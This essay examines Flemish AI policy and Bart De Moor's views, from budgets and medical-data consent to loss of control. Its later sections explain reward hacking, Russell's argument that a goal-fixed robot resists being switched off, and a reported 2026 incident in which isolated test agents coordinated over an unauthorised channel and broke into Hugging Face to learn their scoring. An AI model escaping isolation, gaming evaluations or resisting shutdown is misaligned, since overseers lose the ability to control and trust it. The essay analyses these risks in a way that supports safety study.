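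De Moor reported in his 2023 essay that the Flemish AI Academy, which he chairs, organised hundreds of activities a year. That figure indicates effort, but it doesn't measure how much participants learned or whether the activities helped them keep their jobs.

### Flemish niches and the budget

De Moor and colleagues have little patience with "jeremiads" about Europe's lack of its own Google or Amazon, or about foreign buyers of successful Flemish companies. They would rather have Flanders compete internationally in selected niches, including intensive care, cancer diagnosis, smart grids, ports, railways, air quality and cultural heritage. Their models are research centres such as imec (nanotechnology) and VIB (biotechnology). Researchers initiated both, and the government then provided substantial funding and set performance targets every five years.

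De Roo and colleagues cite a forecast of 650 billion dollars in worldwide investment in data centres in 2026, well over ten thousand times the annual budget of the Flemish AI programme. Flanders can't match that spending, but it has hospitals, ports and data about its own grid, which supports the case for niche products. Those products may still run on other people's technology, however. American companies have about 80% of the European cloud market, according to the same members of parliament, so a Flemish hospital system could depend on a foreign supplier for its computing power. De Moor and colleagues also call their list of possible niches inexhaustible, so it does little to narrow the choice.

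The programme's 32 million euros a year are divided as follows:

| Purpose | Million euros a year |
|---|---|
| Strategic basic research | 12 |
| Subsidies for companies developing AI | 15 |
| Training, ethics and public outreach | 5 |

In December 2023 De Moor complained that the Flemish government had unexpectedly decided not to raise these budgets for 2024. He found this regrettable because international experts had judged the research extremely positively and because every neighbouring country and region was spending considerably more than before, though he gave no figures for them. A freeze also reduces how much research the budgets can fund, since Belgian wages rise automatically with inflation and staff took up 73% of the research money.

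The independent evaluation supports part of De Moor's case. The Flemish government hired the consultancy Technopolis to review its AI policy plan over 2019–2023. Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023), in *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* ("The evaluation of the Flemish AI policy plan"), found that the research was of high and often world-leading quality. The researchers had won seven European Research Council grants and attracted more outside funding than they received in subsidy, although relatively little of that outside funding came from private sources.

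The evaluators found much weaker results for companies. They considered the programme's stated aim of giving companies "an impulse" too vague to count as a result. Activities had reached several thousand companies, but AI use hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, which the evaluators acknowledged was a short period, and they could not demonstrate an effect on the economy. They also found too few links between the laboratories and the companies that might use their results. Companies left some of the subsidies unused.

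De Moor's praise is therefore fair for the research, but he was asking for more money for the whole programme, and nearly half of the programme's money goes to companies. The later jump in AI use doesn't prove that the subsidies worked, because most of it came from generative AI and text analysis, which companies could buy from foreign suppliers without help from Flanders.

The evaluators recommended continuing the programme with specific, measurable targets. It continued, and De Roo and colleagues reported that 300 researchers at eleven institutions were working in it in April 2026. Its current budget is less clear. The OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), an entry in a policy database, still gives 32 million euros a year, but that figure may be repeated from the 2019 plan. The coalition agreement for 2024–2029 sets a target of raising public and private spending on all research and development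 from about 3.5% of the region's economic output in 2023 to 5%.

Flanders has also gained access to more computing power. In 2025, Belgium applied for an "AI Factory Antenna", a European scheme that will connect Belgian companies, researchers and public bodies to the supercomputers Jupiter in Germany and LUMI in Finland. In June 2026, Drimble's *Vlaanderen richt Hoge AI-raad op* (2026) ("Flanders sets up High AI Council") reported plans for a council to advise the Flemish government on its own use of AI and on AI's effects on the labour market.

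The Netherlands has also kept spending on AI. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) describes an investment in AI infrastructure, safety and support for smaller businesses. The sum is nearly four times the Flemish annual budget, but the Netherlands has more than twice as many people. It comes to roughly 6.70 euros per inhabitant, against about 4.70 euros a year in Flanders, so the Dutch are spending more per person only if the money doesn't have to last much longer than a year.

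## Which risks De Moor takes seriously, including loss of control

Most of the risks De Moor discusses come from people, such as politicians who don't understand AI and governments that use it for surveillance or war. He doesn't seem to have published a clear opinion on human extinction or on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

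### The democratic, legal and ethical deficits

De Moor and colleagues write that new system technologies leave society with democratic, legal and ethical deficits. The democratic deficit is a lack of understanding. Citizens hear only one side, and politicians sometimes make drastic decisions without enough scientific evidence. They propose better training and scientific information for ministers and members of parliament. This is sensible, but many of the people who know most about AI sell it or receive public money to study it, as De Moor does. Parliament would also need to hear from experts with nothing to gain from its decisions.

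The legal deficit consists of gaps in the law. Companies may assume that anything the law doesn't forbid is allowed, and sometimes a court has to decide. In his December 2023 essay in the report by Nowotny and colleagues, De Moor adds that parliaments and governments are often too slow, and sometimes act only after something has gone wrong. Flanders has an extra difficulty because it makes its own innovation policy, but the Belgian federal government represents it internationally. De Moor and colleagues think the two governments still lack good agreements about this, even as European rules on AI become more important.

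The ethical deficit appears when engineers know how to build something but society hasn't decided what it wants. For example, a hospital may be able to predict which patients will probably die within a week, but someone must decide whether to tell their families. De Moor and colleagues point out that earlier technologies raised similar questions, such as whether to modify genes. They think many of the questions about AI come from the growing autonomy of automated systems.

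De Moor also writes that the democratic deficit regularly leads to overregulation, which can slow innovation. This is a little at odds with his complaint that laws come too late, but they can both be true, since a badly informed parliament may impose strict rules on harmless uses of AI and overlook dangerous ones. In that case, parliament's ignorance is a reason to improve the rules, which doesn't necessarily mean having fewer of them.

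### Surveillance, courts and the arms race

One of the essay's examples is a system that identifies traffic offenders by facial recognition. The government punishes them by taking away some of their "social credits", and they can then no longer get a loan. De Moor and colleagues also mention early publications on using AI for some kinds of court judgment, without saying whether they approve.

The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, now covers both examples. It bans social scoring that punishes people in an unrelated part of life, as the refused loan would. Judges may use AI to help them research facts and apply the law, but the Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires human oversight. The EU changed several of the Act's deadlines, postponing some, when it approved an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, according to *brAInfood* (2026), a timeline from Kenniscentrum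 Data & Maatschappij, the Flemish AI programme's centre for ethics and law.

Oversight won't settle every dispute about fairness. In Hasselt, De Moor showed a diagram of eight obstacles to fair AI, including the lack of a universal definition of fairness. Suppose 50% of applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 25% in another. A bank that could predict this perfectly could lend to everyone who would repay, which seems fair, but it would approve 50% of the first group and only 25% of the second. To make the rates equal, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't. Another of the eight obstacles is the need for sensitive data, because the bank can't compare the groups unless it knows who belongs to which.

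De Moor and colleagues also expect a geopolitical arms race in AI and cybersecurity, if it hasn't already begun. They stress that nearly all important inventions have "dual use", civilian and military, as chemistry led to dynamite and nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs. They want a wider public and parliamentary debate about this, and think Flanders will probably have to give up its naive attitude of "we don't take part in that".

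They don't say what Flanders should do instead. It could pay for better defences against cyberattacks, develop weapons, or check more carefully who gets access to its research, which are very different policies. The AI Act offers little guidance, because it exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes. In November 2023 De Moor showed a European request for member states to assess the security and leakage of technologies such as AI, and wrote "Dual use ??" below it. The essay doesn't mention that an arms race might also make loss of control more likely, since governments that fear falling behind have less time to test their systems.

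### Does Europe regulate too much?

De Moor writes in the December 2023 essay that governments have no choice but to develop new regulation and worldwide protocols, limit risks and protect everyone involved. But he and his colleagues complain that Europe sometimes tries so hard to be the best pupil in the class that it makes full use of AI impossible. They repeat a quip that the United States innovates, the Chinese copy and the Europeans regulate.

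Their own essay has evidence against this complaint. According to the AI barometer, worries about data protection, legal responsibility and ethics seem to have a rather limited effect on whether companies adopt AI, and a shortage of knowledge and skills matters more. Regulation may still be a serious obstacle in fields such as medicine, but the survey doesn't suggest that it holds back Flemish companies in general.

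By November 2023 De Moor at least wanted his audiences to question the quip. In Dublin, he put "True ???" under it. The same slide and the one before it summarise an executive order by President Biden, which required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the US government. The order was a good reason to doubt the quip, because it meant that the US, which supposedly only innovates, was regulating too. Four days later in Hasselt, De Moor added a second version, in which Europe deals with values and the US with "value creation", also followed by "True ???". His slides don't include an answer. The quip became somewhat more accurate about the federal government after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

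### Medical data and presumed consent

The essay's main example of overregulation is medical data. De Moor and his colleagues write that sharing it has become almost impossible, partly because of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Most rules require patients to opt in, and few do so spontaneously. De Moor and his colleagues would prefer an opt-out system like Belgium's for organ donation, where the law presumes consent unless a person has refused.

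The difference could be large. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, and 1 in 1,000 has a rare cancer. If 10% of patients opt in, researchers can expect data on about 10 cases, compared with 95 if consent is presumed and 5% opt out. An opt-in system can also give a distorted sample. The *Nature* comment by Hanson and colleagues in De Moor's Dublin slides mentions algorithms that diagnose skin conditions less accurately in Black people because the training data came mainly from white people. Presumed consent would help if some groups are less likely to fill in a form, but it can't add patients whom the hospital never treated.

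The comparison with organ donation has limits. A medical record usually concerns someone who is still alive, and thieves can copy it any number of times, whereas surgeons remove an organ once, after the donor's death. If an employer learns of a mental illness from a stolen record, the patient can't take the information back. De Moor and colleagues also argue that patients often know too little to opt in, but those patients may also know too little to opt out. A fair system would have to tell everyone about the choice and make it easy to refuse.

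They reply to the privacy objection that the system must absolutely guarantee privacy and anonymity, and that adequate technical solutions exist. In his undated seminar, De Moor sketched one in which hospitals, doctors' practices and other organisations keep their private data locally and interact on a "need to know" basis. Federated learning is a common way to do this. Each hospital trains the same model on its own patients' records, which stay at the hospital, and sends only the model's adjusted numbers to a coordinator, who averages them. If a hospital with 300 patients arrives at 1.0 for one of these numbers and a hospital with 100 patients arrives at 2.0, the weighted average is (300 × 1.0 + 100 × 2.0) ÷ 400 = 1.25, and both hospitals start the next round from that value.

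This reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee anonymity. Attackers can sometimes work out from a model's numbers whether a particular patient was in the training data. Removing names isn't enough either, because a postcode, a date of birth and a rare disease may together identify one person. Engineers can add random noise to hide individuals, but too much noise makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases. Even so, "adequate" solutions exist for many projects.

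European law has since moved towards the opt-out proposal. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will let researchers use health records, including to train AI, without asking each patient. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for some important public purposes. Researchers need a permit and must work in a secure computing environment. They get anonymised data unless the project requires records that still have a code for each patient. Nobody may use the data for advertising or to set a patient's insurance premium. Most of these rules will apply from March 2029.

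The regulation supports De Moor and colleagues' position on consent but weakens their complaint about Europe, because European legislators adopted much the same solution. The GDPR was also less strict than they implied. It allows research on medical data without consent if EU or national law provides suitable safeguards. However, countries and hospitals interpret this rule differently, which does make sharing data difficult.

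At athumi, which he chairs, De Moor takes a different approach to the same problem. In his Hasselt slides, he lists citizens' distrust of companies as an obstacle to data sharing, and on the next slide he promises that citizens can take part "without relinquishing control of their data". A personal vault whose owner decides who gets access is closer to opting in. The two approaches can coexist, for example with vaults for commercial services and presumed consent for medical research, but people who distrust companies will probably want to know which ones are behind the research.

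### What De Moor has said about loss of control

De Moor's essays don't discuss loss of control. They come closest in one essay where De Moor and colleagues recommend two books by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, including *Human Compatible* (2019), which is largely about how people could lose control of AI. They recommend it as reading on the current state of AI and don't mention its warning. For the ethics of automation and shared responsibility, they refer readers to a book by the Leuven philosopher Lode Lauwaert.

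In Dublin and Hasselt, De Moor asked whether AI systems can learn to make ethical choices and to deal with differing opinions, but he doesn't answer these questions in the slides. They matter for control because a system that acts on its own needs a way to decide between conflicting wishes.

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Russell, signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. There is no evidence of whether De Moor signed it. His essays and slides don't mention the letter, and the record of his later talks is too thin to tell, since KU Leuven lists only the title of the March 2025 lecture.

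The essay proposes a Flemish council for thinking about the future that would follow developments in science and technology and estimate their effects on society. Loss of control would be an obvious subject for it.

### Does "it is only automation" answer the warning?

De Moor and colleagues mention that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), raised concerns about automation more than 60 years ago. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that machines that learn can develop strategies their designers didn't foresee, and can act too fast for people to intervene. He concluded that people have to be sure the goal they give such a machine is what they really want. One of his illustrations was a story in which a couple wish on a magic monkey's paw for 200 pounds and receive it as compensation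 for their son's death in a factory.

Control engineers know this problem. Suppose an engineer sets a river controller to minimise the number of flooded houses in a town, but forgets a village downstream. If one plan would flood 10 houses, all in the town, and another would flood 200, all in the village, the controller chooses the second because its objective function counts only the town. It does this even though its sensors and calculations are correct. A more powerful controller, with more gates to move, would be even better at protecting the town by flooding the village.

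De Moor therefore doesn't answer Wiener by arguing that AI is automation, because Wiener was writing about automation. The river controller isn't conscious, and it does harm by doing exactly what the engineer asked. De Moor's argument only addresses a different fear, that a machine will one day become conscious and start to hate people.

A better answer is that engineers can correct their mistakes. Someone sees water in the village, opens another gate by hand and rewrites the objective. This works if people notice in time and the machine doesn't stop them. Russell worries that it might stop them. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

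Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine calculates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If it first lets the user approve or stop the plan, and the user judges correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone. The advantage shrinks if the user often judges wrongly, and disappears if the machine is certain that the plan is good.

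### The Hugging Face break-in

Wiener's problem is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

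Dooms, the Brussels mathematician who calls such escapes design errors, argues that software has no intentions. She explains the behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training favours those that earn more reward. The resulting strategy may be very different from a person's, and the training can reward unwanted behaviour.

For example, suppose an agent earns an average of 0.3 points by solving tasks honestly and 0.9 by finding out how the scoring works and exploiting it. Training will tend to reinforce the second strategy unless the penalties for it average more than 0.6 points. If the developers catch only 1 in 10 cases, each penalty has to be more than 6 points. A developer who doesn't know how many cases go undetected can't reliably set the penalty high enough.

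Dooms's explanation is close to Wiener's argument, because a badly designed reward is a badly chosen goal. Engineers can also use it to work out where to look for a solution. But calling the break-in a design error is reassuring only if developers can find such errors before the errors cause serious damage, and in this case the isolation had failed too.

De Moor's programme relies partly on keeping a person involved in decisions, and a diagram he showed in Hasselt lists "human-in-the-loop" as one of the conditions for trust. That works for a grid operator who approves a few changes a day. But if 1,200 agents each take one action a minute, they take 72,000 an hour. A person who checks one every ten seconds gets through 360 an hour, so the developer would need 200 people checking constantly. In practice, other software has to do most of the monitoring, and people have to trust that software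 as well.

The break-in is a long way from human extinction, which would require AI systems to do harm on a vastly larger scale and keep people from stopping them. OpenAI was also testing the agents' hacking skills, so it isn't surprising that they looked for weaknesses. But the case shows that agents can defeat important restrictions, whether or not they are conscious or intelligent. The latest talk on De Moor's list took place 16 months before the break-in, so his published views don't take it into account.

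### Other Flemish researchers

The sociologist Ine Van Hoyweghen of KU Leuven is more explicit than De Moor. In her introduction to the report by Nowotny and colleagues, she writes that the focus on existential risk distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. She warns that biased and opaque algorithms could deny people benefits, medical care or asylum. The deficits De Moor describes are closer to these concerns than to those in the open letter about a pause.

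Van Hoyweghen's objection is about where attention should go, so it doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely. Politicians do have limited time, and people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm need help now. But some measures address both present harms and loss of control. For example, independent testing before release can reveal discrimination as well as attempts to get around restrictions. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it harder to treat control as purely a future problem.

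In the same report, the KU Leuven psychologist Johan Wagemans comes closer to the automation argument. He regards AI as a machine whose apparent intentions always come from people, and he thinks users can keep control of their own behaviour if they know a system's goals and roughly how it learned. That is reasonable advice for recommendations and images, which he is mainly discussing, but it helps less when developers don't know what their own agents are doing.

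Jan Rabaey, a Belgian-born electrical engineer, grants that human extinction is possible. His position shows that engineers can take the danger seriously and still see AI as a machine.
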